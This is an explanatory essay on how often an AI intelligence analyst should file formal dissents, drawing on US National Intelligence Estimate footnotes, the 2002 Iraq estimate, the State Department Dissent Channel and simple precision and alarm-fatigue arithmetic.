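# How often an AI intelligence analyst should register formal disagreement

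## Formal dissent in intelligence work, and why an AI analyst changes its frequency

In intelligence work, a formal dissent is a recorded disagreement with a judgment that the responsible analysts or agencies have already reached. The dissenter sends it to the people who read that judgment, or to senior officials, and expects them to notice it. Governments have allowed such dissents for decades, but analysts and agencies use them sparingly, partly because dissenting has downsides for them. An AI system reviewing the same judgments could dissent from every one using only some computing time, and readers might then stop reading its dissents.

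No intelligence agency has publicly said that it gives an AI system a right of formal dissent, so designers have no track record to show how often such a system should dissent or what combination of stakes and confidence should trigger it. The evidence has to come instead from human dissenters, warning systems in hospitals and control towers, software that interrupts people at work, and tests of language models.

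### How analysts and agencies agree a judgment

*AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret these things for them. The service then gives them a set of judgments.

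The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the United States' intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analytic writing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines judgments as conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis and assumptions, and analysts must keep them visibly separate from the information itself. When analysts say how likely something is, they must use a short list of terms with set percentage ranges, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. They rate confidence separately, based on how good the evidence and reasoning are, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

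The most formal US intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a forward-looking assessment made on behalf of all the agencies. Senior policymakers typically request one, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. A national intelligence officer, the senior analyst for the subject, then circulates terms of reference that set the key questions, drafting duties and schedule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that the officer picks a lead drafter, and that the National Intelligence Council, the body within ODNI that produces estimates, typically reviews the draft before the agencies see it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, senior officials from the agencies then go through the draft together, the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence formally consider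 it, and the finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. The whole process can take a long time, though the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons took four weeks.

Nearly all the arguing happens during that joint review, and readers see little of it. An agency's representative objects to a sentence, and the drafter softens it. John McLaughlin, a deputy director of central intelligence who had run the estimates process, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation waters judgments down. The drawback of settling differences by redrafting is that the reader gets a vaguer sentence and no sign that anyone disputed it.

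Formal dissent begins when this bargaining ends. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, discusses coordination of the draft, final clearance by the interagency board, and "final and formal" dissent under separate headings (Kent, 1975). An old CIA account of the same board mentions "the usual footnote of dissent" for members who could not accept the chairman's view. In another CIA description, any member of the intelligence community has the right to dissent from any or all parts of an estimate. The statute is weaker because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it requires alternate views only when the Council considers them appropriate.

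A logged disagreement is one that stays in the drafting file or in a system's own records. It may be as well argued as a dissent, but it doesn't take up the time of readers who had no part in the drafting. This difference matters a good deal when the objector is an AI.

Analysts can also complain about how colleagues reached a judgment. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure first uses the home agency's procedures, then goes to an ombuds at ODNI if those procedures fail or would not preserve confidentiality. Policymakers do not ordinarily read these complaints. But under ODNI's standards, agencies should bring significant differences of substance to customers' attention, whatever the product.

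The CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*. Two people familiar with the matter said production had slowed, but an ODNI official said output was close to its historic trend, and the CIA said it "participates fully". If production has slowed, there are now fewer judgments agreed across agencies to dissent from.

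### What AI systems do in analysis in 2026

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covered the speech, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human was involved in writing it. Neither article gives the report's subject or readers, or says whether anyone checked it before it went out, so it is hard to know how significant the milestone is.

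Ellis expects to have "AI co-workers" in all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards and flag trends, though he insisted that they would not do the analysts' thinking. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also lists verifying findings, and a commentary in The Cipher Brief adds testing conclusions. Ellis says officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

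Events since April have mostly concerned speed and organisation. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the agencies to buy AI faster, and that the National Security Agency planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a mission centre for AI. New US guidelines did not directly settle how much human involvement the tools require (Insurance Journal, 2026). The CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that good intelligence needs good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". According to The Cipher Brief, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

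None of these lists includes dissent, but little would need to change for an AI tool to produce it. ODNI's standards call for plausible alternative hypotheses, an acknowledgement of significant contrary information, and an explanation whenever a major judgment has changed. A tool that compares a draft with those standards will therefore produce objections, such as that the draft ignores a rival explanation or leaves out a contrary report. At present, such an objection would go to the analyst, who could accept or ignore it. To make it a formal dissent, an agency would need to send it to someone other than the analyst and decide which objections qualify.

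The best reason to register a formal dissent, even when the analyst has already seen the objection, is that the people who settled a judgment may share the assumption that makes it wrong. The Congressional Research Service says that the 2002 Iraq estimate relied heavily on widely accepted judgments, and an objection raised only with people who accept those judgments can be dropped without anyone else hearing it. However, no rule yet covers how much weight a machine's disagreement should carry. The Cipher Brief lists the level of confidence that should accompany machine-generated insights as an open question, and ODNI's directive assigns duties to analysts and agencies, with no provision for software.

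### The cost that keeps human dissent rare

Dissent takes time, since someone has to write it and defend it in front of colleagues who would like to finish. It also puts the dissenter's standing at risk. Colleagues soon stop consulting an analyst who objects to everything, and an agency known for dissenting footnotes has less influence in the next negotiation. Dissent can also endanger a career. ODNI's directive tells the ombuds to work confidentially so that analysts can raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", which suggests that reprisal does happen. In The Straits Times, two former officials and one serving official say that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House in their assessments, for fear of political retaliation. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), an article by a former CIA analyst, argues that the second Trump administration's firings and clearance revocations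 teach analysts to keep silent.

Formal dissent can take a week and use up some goodwill. This usefully discourages trivial disagreement, because few people will go through it over an adverb. It also means that a colleague who does dissent is probably serious.

But the filter is crude, because the personal consequences of a dissent depend on who the dissenter is and on the political climate, and only loosely on how important the point is or how strong the evidence is. When retaliation is likely, the first dissents to disappear will probably be those that contradict what the leadership wants to hear, including some of the most valuable. The human rate of dissent is therefore a poor target for an AI analyst to copy, since it reflects what people could safely say.

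An AI system has no promotion to lose, and a second objection takes it about as little effort as the first. But each dissent still takes readers' time and effort. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to approve the product. Machine dissents would join the same queue. US agencies produce thousands of assessments a year, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a system that dissented from one in ten would send out hundreds of dissents.

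Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold of stakes and confidence above which a disagreement becomes a formal dissent. Stakes here means the loss if a wrong agreed judgment goes uncorrected. A fixed quota, say five dissents a month, would also limit the number, but it would allow only five even in a month when the analysts had misjudged a war, the same as in a quiet month.

### One thousand judgments

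Suppose analysts agree on 1,000 judgments, of which 50 are materially wrong, a base rate of 5%. A lenient system flags 80% of the wrong judgments and 10% of the right ones. A stricter system flags 50% of the wrong judgments and 1% of the right ones. A third system dissents from every judgment.

| | Lenient | Strict | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents sent | 135 | about 35 | 1,000 |
| Dissents that are right | 40 | 25 | 50 |
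| False dissents | 95 | about 10 | 950 |
| Precision | 30% | about 72% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 25 | 0 |

A false dissent is a dissent from a judgment that was right. Precision is the share of dissents that turn out to be right, and the hit rate is the share of materially wrong judgments that draw a dissent. A system that always dissents has a perfect hit rate but is useless, because its precision equals the base rate of wrong judgments, so readers learn nothing about any particular judgment from its dissent.

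The lenient system has low precision mainly because right judgments far outnumber wrong ones. It mistakenly flags 10% of the 950 right judgments, or 95, and correctly flags 80% of the 50 wrong ones, or 40. If *b* is the base rate of wrong judgments, *h* the hit rate and *f* the share of right judgments flagged by mistake, precision is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The same system's precision would fall to about 7% if only 1% of judgments were wrong, and rise to 67% if 20% were. A threshold that works for a desk covering a chaotic civil war may therefore produce far too many false alarms for one covering routine trade statistics.

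Averages also make the lenient setting look better than it is. Moving from strict to lenient adds about 100 dissents and catches 15 more errors, so only about 15% of the *additional* dissents are right, and readers examine nearly six false ones for each extra error found. That effort is well worth it to correct a misjudged missile programme, but probably not a slightly wrong harvest forecast. Designers of interruption software have turned this kind of trade-off into a formula.

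All of this assumes that readers keep reading the dissents. If they study every dissent from the strict system, they see 25 real errors. Assuming they skip dissents at random, the lenient system does better only if they study more than 25 in 40 of its dissents, or about 63%. Below that share, they notice fewer real errors with the lenient system, even though it finds more. Hospitals call the same problem alarm fatigue, a sustained fall in appropriate responses to warnings because there are too many warnings or too many of them are false.

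To apply a threshold, the system has to state how sure it is, and its stated probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% prove true. If a calibrated system dissents only when it puts the chance of material error above one half, then over many cases at least half its dissents will be right. If it is overconfident, and its 70% claims come true 40% of the time, far more of its dissents will be wrong than the threshold should allow. Calibration alone is not enough. If 5% of the 1,000 judgments were wrong, a system that gave every one a 5% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which ones were wrong.

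The example also assumes that someone can tell which judgments were wrong, which is difficult when the judgments are probabilities. If analysts call an event "likely", meaning 70%, and it does not happen, they may have made no mistake, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. Some disagreements would also not show in the official wording, because analysts who estimate 60% and a system that estimates 75% would both write "likely".

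Human analysts have also left little record to compare with. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used ODNI's probability framework, because analysts find it restrictive and cumbersome. An agency could at least require an AI system to attach a numerical probability to every disagreement, including those it only logs.

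## Dissenting footnotes in US National Intelligence Estimates

US agencies have been able to dissent from National Intelligence Estimates since the series began in 1950, usually in footnotes. Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimates, explained the rules in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976). Each estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and presided over the other agencies. The heads of those agencies could argue with the Director but not outvote him, and he could not make them agree. An agency head who still disagreed could say so in a footnote.

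A dissenting footnote could hold the majority view. In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), Kent recalls a director who was willing to publish an estimate even if every other agency dissented from it. In 1956 another director, Allen Dulles, was alone in thinking that a moderate shipment of mostly defensive arms to Israel had an even chance of avoiding the worst Arab reaction. Dulles could not dissent from his own estimate, so he put the majority's view in one paragraph and his own in the next.

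### How an agency takes a footnote

Kent's board sent a draft to the agencies, then went through it paragraph by paragraph with their representatives. Rewording settled many of the minor objections. Sometimes a representative argued for colleagues whose view he might not share. When the chairman had heard enough, he ended the discussion and offered the representative the chance to dissent. If the difference was serious and neither side would move, the representative could enter a reservation (a provisional dissent) and take the matter to the head of his agency.

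The agency heads then met under the Director to clear the estimate. Kent supposed that each had decided beforehand whether to dissent outright, join another agency with a similar view, or try once more to get the Director to soften the text. Dissenters could write more or less what they liked, and one director said they could even write the Lord's Prayer. But one agency wanted several hundred words of dissent repeated under the conclusions at the front, where hurried readers would see them. The chairman made the agency settle for a short version that referred readers to the full argument.

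Custom also discouraged dissenters from mentioning that their earlier dissents had since been accepted. This kept the footnotes civil, but it left out the dissenter's record, which would have helped readers weigh the new dissent. An agency using an AI analyst would do better to print the system's precision to date beside each dissent.

Kent thought the right to dissent improved the main text too. If the agencies had needed to agree on everything, he argued, they would have produced platitudes, and if the Director had forced his view on them, they would have rebelled. So he pressed objectors to dissent openly rather than try to blur the wording. A human dissent can be useful even when it is wrong, because it lets the drafters keep a clear sentence. An AI analyst's dissent would have the same benefit only if the system could otherwise delay the draft.

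### Kent's nearest thing to a test

Kent gives no test for when a dissent is worth making. The closest he comes is describing how the chairman of the drafting meeting quickly judged the importance of a disputed point. If the point was marginal, the chairman also considered how hard the objecting representative would fight for it and whether it would end up as a formal footnote, and he preferred to settle it on the spot. If the point affected the sense of the paper, he would not compromise, and he urged the representative to record a dissent so that work could continue.

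Importance in this calculation corresponds roughly to stakes. A person's persistence is a rough sign of confidence, since most people eventually give up a point they only half believe. Software can repeat an objection indefinitely, so its persistence doesn't indicate confidence, and an AI analyst would need another measure.

Some of the dissents Kent describes had little evidence behind them. One estimate considered how an important Third World country would behave if the United States and the Soviet Union went to war. The board judged that the country almost certainly would not side with the Soviets voluntarily, but one agency thought it probably would. Kent admits that neither side had much to go on. A confidence threshold would have excluded that dissent as written, but not necessarily the objection that nobody could be almost certain of the answer. An AI analyst should be able to dissent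 from an overconfident judgment without being sure of an alternative.

Other dissents served the dissenter's interests. When the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in building one. Naval intelligence dissented when an estimate suggested that North Vietnam could move supplies south in coastal junks, because stopping that traffic was the Navy's job. Kent, who was on the other side of these arguments, concedes that many officers sincerely equated their service's strength with the country's safety. Still, his examples suggest that dissent does not always hurt the dissenter. The Navy had more to lose by staying silent, which would have looked like an admission of failure.

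Before 1950, the agency heads did not personally approve the CIA's estimates. In the 1976 typescript, Kent says that this allowed some "captious" dissent by analysts. He gives no figures, and he was comparing the old system with one he had run himself. But those analysts are the closest human precedent for an AI that can dissent without anyone's approval. One remedy, requiring a senior official to sign every AI dissent, would reduce the number, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with how important the disagreements are.

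### Why footnotes are scarcer than disagreements

Robert Carlin was a division chief in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) from 1989 to 2002. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, he writes that INR probably takes more footnotes for its size than any other intelligence office. He says one might expect more footnotes overall, since intelligence analysts rarely agree on anything, and gives several reasons why there aren't more. Analysts are willing to take a footnote, but their superiors lose their nerve. Agencies sometimes stay silent and hope that INR will object. And an agency that takes a series of footnotes starts to look like it is whining.

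The superiors' hesitation is partly useful because, as Carlin describes it, they wonder whether the point is significant enough to justify the fuss. But they also wonder whether they want to be seen disagreeing with something as grand as an intelligence assessment. That worry would deter important dissents at least as much as trivial ones, since important dissents attract more notice.

Waiting for INR to object only suppresses dissent. Agencies could spare readers five footnotes making the same point by joining INR's footnote, but Carlin says that few do. Readers then see a single objection and can't tell whether other agencies share it, or they see none if INR stays silent too. An AI analyst might make this worse. Officials who expect it to object have a better excuse for keeping quiet, and its dissent may replace a human one that readers would have taken more seriously. Nobody has tested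 this, but Carlin says agencies already leave dissent to INR in this way.

The fear of looking whiny limits how many footnotes an agency adds, much as a quota would. An agency that feels it can add only one will probably use it for its most important disagreement, so the limit screens out some less important objections. But when a single estimate is wrong in several places, the agency drops objections it would have footnoted in a better estimate.

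None of these reasons depends much on how likely the dissenter is to be right. Carlin also hints that drafters sometimes change the text late, so that a footnote looks pointless and has to be removed even though the dispute remains. An AI analyst could at least catch that trick by comparing each draft with the last and checking whether its objection still applies.

### How many dissents there have been

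Nobody seems to have published a count of dissents across the declassified estimates, so the human rate of dissent is unknown. Abbot Smith, a colleague of Kent's, says only that many estimates include one or more dissenting footnotes. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he reckoned that the agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 estimates in nearly twenty years, containing at least 25,000 judgments. That is about 17 to 21 judgments per estimate, and probably more.

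Given these figures, the lenient system in the earlier example, which dissented from 13.5% of judgments, would average two or three dissents per estimate. The strict system, at about 3.5%, would average roughly two dissents in every three estimates. Carlin's remarks suggest that readers would soon tire of the lenient system. Smith also guessed that the vast majority of judgments were correct, mostly because they were easy to get right, so a good system's dissents should cluster on the difficult minority.

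It is also unclear how often human dissents were right. Starting in 1956, Kent's office spent almost three years comparing about a hundred old estimates with later events. The comparisons worked reasonably well for quantities such as economic growth, but on less tangible questions the office often had only a newer estimate to compare the old one with.

The closest thing to a systematic survey is *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012), which examined how 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 handled uncertainty. It found that 200 considered a single possibility without explaining any alternative, and that only 16 used numbers to express probability. The paper favors estimates that set out several scenarios with the likelihood and consequences of each, as a 1990 estimate on the Soviet Union did. It argues that agencies would then have less to fight over,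 because nobody would have to choose a single scenario.

Under this approach, some disagreements that now need a footnote could become a second column of probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that analysts would still disagree about the numbers, but readers could see whether the gap was five percentage points or fifty. This would suit an AI analyst, which could supply its own column for every estimate and reserve formal dissent for large gaps on important questions.

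### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, Congress was about to vote on using force against Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) calls that month's estimate the authoritative assessment of the threat available to members of Congress. Most agencies believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme after UN inspectors left in 1998. They judged it could build a weapon within several months to a year if it obtained enough fissile material from abroad.

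INR agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. But in its dissent, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, it said the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme to get them. It also doubted reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The Energy Department had a narrower objection, about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Energy, whose laboratories had long experience with centrifuges, thought they probably were not, and INR accepted its view.

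After the invasion, US inspectors found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. INR was right on both points. Energy was right about the tubes but agreed with the majority that the programme was under way, so its record was one correct dissent and one missed error. Neither agency dissented from the mistaken judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

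INR's main dissent was in a text box at the end of the estimate's opening section, where Friedman and Zeckhauser think it was almost impossible to miss. But the box had two paragraphs, and 42 paragraphs supporting the majority came before it. Energy's view of the tubes appeared in the same section as a brief aside, and INR's doubts about African uranium were in an annex. White House officials told reporters in July 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate. Press accounts suggest that few members of Congress read beyond the summary.

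The public saw even less of the dispute. A week before the vote, the CIA released an unclassified version, and the Carnegie Endowment found striking differences between it and the classified original. The CIA mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name their agencies and left out INR's doubts about the programme as a whole.

INR's wording may also have weakened its dissent. Carlin, who worked there until that year, says that a good footnote gives a rival conclusion and the reason for it, but that many say only that the evidence is insufficient. INR's dissent was mostly of the second kind. It gave no probability, so a reader could not tell whether INR put the chance of an active programme at 5% or 40%. A policymaker who feared an Iraqi bomb might have accepted everything INR wrote and still found the risk intolerable.

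It's hard to know how much a better dissent would have changed. Kent thought that intelligence often has little influence on policy, however good it is, and the administration might have gone to war regardless of the footnotes. But the case shows that a dissent on a question with very high stakes can be rare, correct and prominent and still fail, so getting the frequency right solves only part of the designer's problem.

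Forty years earlier, a correct disagreement had led to action without a footnote. In September 1962, Kent's board judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. John McCone, then the Director, disagreed. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited Kent's essays, writes that the missiles were discovered only because McCone ignored his analysts' advice and pressed for reconnaissance flights. INR's analysts were as right as McCone, but they lacked his power to get someone to check. An AI analyst's dissent would probably be more useful if it named an observation that could settle the dispute and went to an official who could order it.

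Kent says that an average estimate took six to eight weeks, and that hurried ones suffered because nobody had time to turn vague unhappiness into a clearly stated dissent. The agencies finished the 2002 Iraq estimate in less than a month. An AI analyst can draft a clear objection in minutes. Hurried judgments are also probably wrong more often, so a larger share of its dissents would be correct. Both are reasons to set a lower threshold for dissenting from rushed estimates.

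### The present rules

Since Iraq, the agencies' written standards have called for more openness about disagreement. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and treats this as most important when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have a large effect. This is the closest the rules come to combining probability with stakes.

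However, the requirement concerns alternatives that the drafters themselves consider. A drafter who gives a rival explanation a one-in-five chance has met it, even if another agency would say four in five. ODNI also lets the agencies decide which of their differences are significant enough to bring to customers, but an AI analyst would need a more exact instruction.

The standards may not last, either. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio, who led a rewrite of the directive in 2014, traces many of the reforms after 2004 to experiments in the 1970s, when there was also a proposal for a standing devil's advocate. Many of those experiments disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war. Carlin is more sceptical, saying that the idea of clearly flagging disagreements comes up now and again but rarely seems to work.

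### When a low rate measures fear

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council produced a memorandum on whether Venezuela's government controlled Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The agencies judged that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. This contradicted a claim the Trump administration was using to justify deportations. FBI analysts agreed with the main judgment but thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies. The Council declassified the memorandum that May after an open-records request. The Associated Press' *Trump's Latest Rejection of Intelligence Assessments Reflects a Long Distrust* (2025) mentions the declassification.

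The same month, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, removed the two senior CIA officers who led the Council. *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* (O'Neill, 2025), an opinion article by a retired CIA executive, presents the dismissals as part of a campaign for "message discipline" and notes that they followed the Venezuela judgment. An unnamed intelligence official gave Reuters a different explanation, in a report carried by Geo News (2026). The official said the two had created a toxic workplace and had a history of politicising intelligence, but offered no evidence.

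If O'Neill's reading is right, people were punished for overseeing an agreed judgment that contradicted the White House. The FBI's partial disagreement was closer to the president's view. Its analysts may well have been sincere, since they cited their own reporting, but in that climate this was the safest kind of dissent to write.

Kent describes an earlier case from the 1960s, when Roger Hilsman, the head of INR, heard President Kennedy say something about Laos that made him think a new estimate would be irrelevant or even offensive to the president. Hilsman tried to have the estimate withdrawn, and when that failed he dissented from all of it. His dissent was therefore not a sign of independence.

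Officials told Reuters that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House, but did not say which topics those analysts avoid, according to the November 2026 report carried by NDTV. The White House did not respond. If the officials are right, formal dissents will become rarer without the judgments getting any better. Analysts who expect trouble will write something safer from the start, which will leave the agencies no disagreement to record in a footnote and may well make the judgments worse.

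The CIA's retreat from joint assessments also leaves fewer judgments to dissent from. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the retreat extended to assessments on the war with Iran and came during a dispute with Gabbard's office over access to intelligence. By November, five current and former officials were saying that none of the Council's assessments had focused on that war.

The CIA and ODNI both deny that their cooperation has broken down, and ODNI's spokeswoman said in June that its staff worked with the CIA every day across the full range of products. One intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months, according to the excerpt in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. Outsiders can't check these accounts because the assessments are classified. An agency that takes no part in an assessment can't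 dissent from it, so few dissents in a year could mean that agencies agreed, were afraid to dissent, or didn't take part.

An AI analyst could make these easier to tell apart by logging every disagreement, including those below the threshold. Suppose officials had to approve its dissents, and they released a quarter of its logged disagreements about harvests but none about Iran, even though the stakes were higher on Iran and the system was just as confident. That gap would be good evidence of suppression. The log would not help if the agency had trained or instructed the system to avoid unwelcome conclusions, because the log would be missing those disagreements too.

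## The State Department's Dissent Channel

Since the early 1970s, American diplomats have been able to use the Dissent Channel to send a formal dissent to the Secretary of State's office without their superiors' agreement. The channel receives about nine messages a year. Diplomats mostly use it to dispute what the government should do, so later events settle fewer of these disputes than disputes over intelligence estimates. But an agency with an AI analyst could copy the channel's requirements that dissenters try other routes first and that officials reply.

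In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt and Holzer trace the channel to the Vietnam War. Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holzer helped run the office that handles dissent messages. In 1970 more than 50 officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. When the letter leaked, President Nixon demanded that the department fire them. The department kept them on, announced a right to dissent in February 1971 and formally created the channel in April 1972.

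### Rules that keep use low

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, limits messages to substantive foreign policy. Complaints about management or personnel do not qualify, and employees who suspect fraud can report it to the inspector general. Earlier practice was looser, and about 50 of the first 200 messages concerned general topics such as housing allowances, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

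This rule sorts messages by subject, which is only loosely related to how much is at stake. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes a message from Panama asking for signs to warn American travellers about danger on the Pan-American highway. The request was minor as foreign policy, but lives may have depended on it, and the signs went up. An AI analyst that could dissent only on important subjects, such as Iran, might still send many trivial objections about them.

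The manual also tells employees to make every effort to report their views through normal channels first. Under another chapter of the State Department manual, when offices can't agree on a proposal, the deciding official must see the dissenting office's case, sometimes in a split memorandum that sets out both positions. Berndt and Holzer say that most dissent happens in such memos, in meetings and in cables. A split memorandum is also a formal dissent, since it puts the disagreement on record before a senior official. Counting these memoranda, the department's rate of formal dissent is higher than nine a year, perhaps much higher.

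Trying everything else first takes time, and many people presumably give up or win a partial concession along the way. An officer writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) calls the channel a "last card" for people who have tried everyone else. Custom limits its use further. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), quotes a retired diplomat who told a colleague not to use the channel unless "this is the issue of her career". The written rules set no quota, but anyone who followed that advice would send only one message in their career.

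The same rule can also increase the number of dissents. In 1977 Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, filed as many as a dozen. His ambassador had disowned his annual report on Australian labour, and the embassy later failed to forward three more reports, so Purcell sent them through the channel. A grievance board found his use of it entirely appropriate. If an AI analyst's dissents at one desk suddenly doubled, its supervisors should check whether the drafters there had stopped answering its objections before raising its threshold for dissent.

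### The duty to reply

The first instructions, issued in November 1971, did not require anyone to act on a dissent. Berndt and Holzer report that the chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers who promoted alternative views, objected. The Open Forum wanted one office to distribute and answer each message, and the department gave the job to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's policy advisers.

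Under the 1998 rules, the Policy Planning Staff immediately copies each message to the Open Forum's chair and to four senior officials, among them the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. It acknowledges the message within two working days and normally gives a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, after clearing the reply with the Open Forum chair. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) gives the same deadlines.

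Each dissent takes up officials' time. Bird describes a dissent message about an issue he did not consider particularly momentous. An officer in Geneva objected to a rule against voting for any new spending by UN bodies. One assistant secretary opposed the message and another supported it, and the dispute went twice to the under secretary and the deputy secretary. They kept the rule but let the US ambassador to the UN make exceptions.

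If a year has about 250 working days and each reply takes 30 to 60 of them, nine messages a year would keep roughly one or two replies in progress at any time. The strict AI system in the earlier example, which sent about 35 dissents per 1,000 judgments, would keep four to eight in progress if it reviewed 1,000 judgments a year. At the same volume, the lenient system's 135 dissents would mean 16 to 32, and a system that always dissented would mean 120 to 240. An agency could decide how many serious replies it can write and set the threshold for dissent accordingly. But that limit would reflect staffing, so it should rise in a year when more judgments are wrong.

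The department has to reply to dissent messages, but its replies can be slow or lack substance. Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus office, dissented from Henry Kissinger's policy there in 1974. Bird says Boyatt waited five months for an answer that only acknowledged receipt. Several former employees told POGO that more recent replies may just restate the administration's position. The channel receives so few messages that volume is unlikely to be the main reason for poor replies. Most dissenters are asking leaders to reverse their own decisions, and that request is no more welcome when dissent is rare.

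The deadline can also be too long. An officer in Poland warned through the channel that martial law was imminent, and the Polish government imposed it before Washington answered. Sixty working days is about twelve weeks, which may suit a dispute over sanctions but not a warning of a coup. The deadline for answering an AI analyst's dissent should depend on how soon the judgment could affect a decision.

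The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the American nuclear industry, does much more than send dissenters a letter. Under its Differing Professional Opinion process, a panel, normally of at least three people, investigates the objection, and a senior manager then rules on it. POGO found that employees used this process a little over three times a year between 2010 and 2018, and used a lighter process, for objecting to decisions still in draft, almost 15 times a year. The same workforce had access to both, so the gap probably reflects differences between the processes, though POGO can't tell how much of it comes from the lighter paperwork and how much from the advantage of objecting early. Most panel cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, but POGO judges that processes that must resolve a dispute are much more likely to lead to identifiable changes than ones that only report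 it.

### Counting the messages

The State Department doesn't publish figures for the channel, so the totals come from a journalist, the diplomats' magazine, congressional researchers and staff with access to the files.

| Source | Period | Messages | Messages in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | 28 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1971 to 1995 | more than 200 | not given |
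| The Foreign Service Journal | first three decades | more than 250 | 30 |
| Berndt and Holzer | retired files, apparently to 2017 | 404 | 33 |

Most of these totals are compatible, because they cover different periods. The total of 123 that some later accounts give for 1971 to 2011 is almost certainly Bird's figure with the wrong end date. The Foreign Service Journal puts the total at 200 by 1991, and its yearly figures for 1994 to 2010 add up to another 106. Berndt and Holzer's average of almost nine a year comes from 404 messages over the 46 years from 1972 to 2017.

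The three figures for 1977 conflict, and none of the sources explains why. They may have used different definitions of a dissent. The Foreign Service Journal also reports that the lowest count in the channel's first three decades was two messages, in 2000. Its yearly figures show one message in 2002, one in 2008 and 14 in 2010.

The channel received almost no messages in 2002, even though the administration was making its case for invading Iraq that year. It received seven in 2003, the year of the invasion. The number of dissents is therefore a poor guide to how much there was to dissent from.

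### What the count leaves out

Nobody has counted the decisions that could have drawn a dissent. Nine messages a year would be a high rate if the department made 50 important decisions a year and a very low one if it made 5,000. Measured against staff instead, the rate is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 people, based on the Congressional Research Service's figure of about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017. That rate is not useful for an AI analyst, which might be a single system reviewing every judgment an agency makes. To calculate its dissent rate, its designers would need to record how many judgments it reviewed, including those it did not dispute.

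The count also treats every message alike, however many people signed it. About 1,000 employees signed the 2017 message against President Trump's first travel ban, according to POGO and the Congressional Research Service, but it counts as one message. By contrast, Purcell's messages may have made up more than a third of the 1977 total. Signatures would mean even less for an AI analyst, because a thousand copies of one model would share the same training and probably the same mistakes. Their agreement should count as roughly one opinion.

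The count also does not show how often the dissenters were right. Berndt and Holzer include a 1978 message about Zaire among those that now seem prescient. It predicted that rivals would overthrow the country's ruler, Mobutu, "sooner or later". They did so in 1997, but because the forecast gave no date, it is hard to say whether it counts as a success after 19 years. An AI analyst's dissent should include a date by which its claim can be checked.

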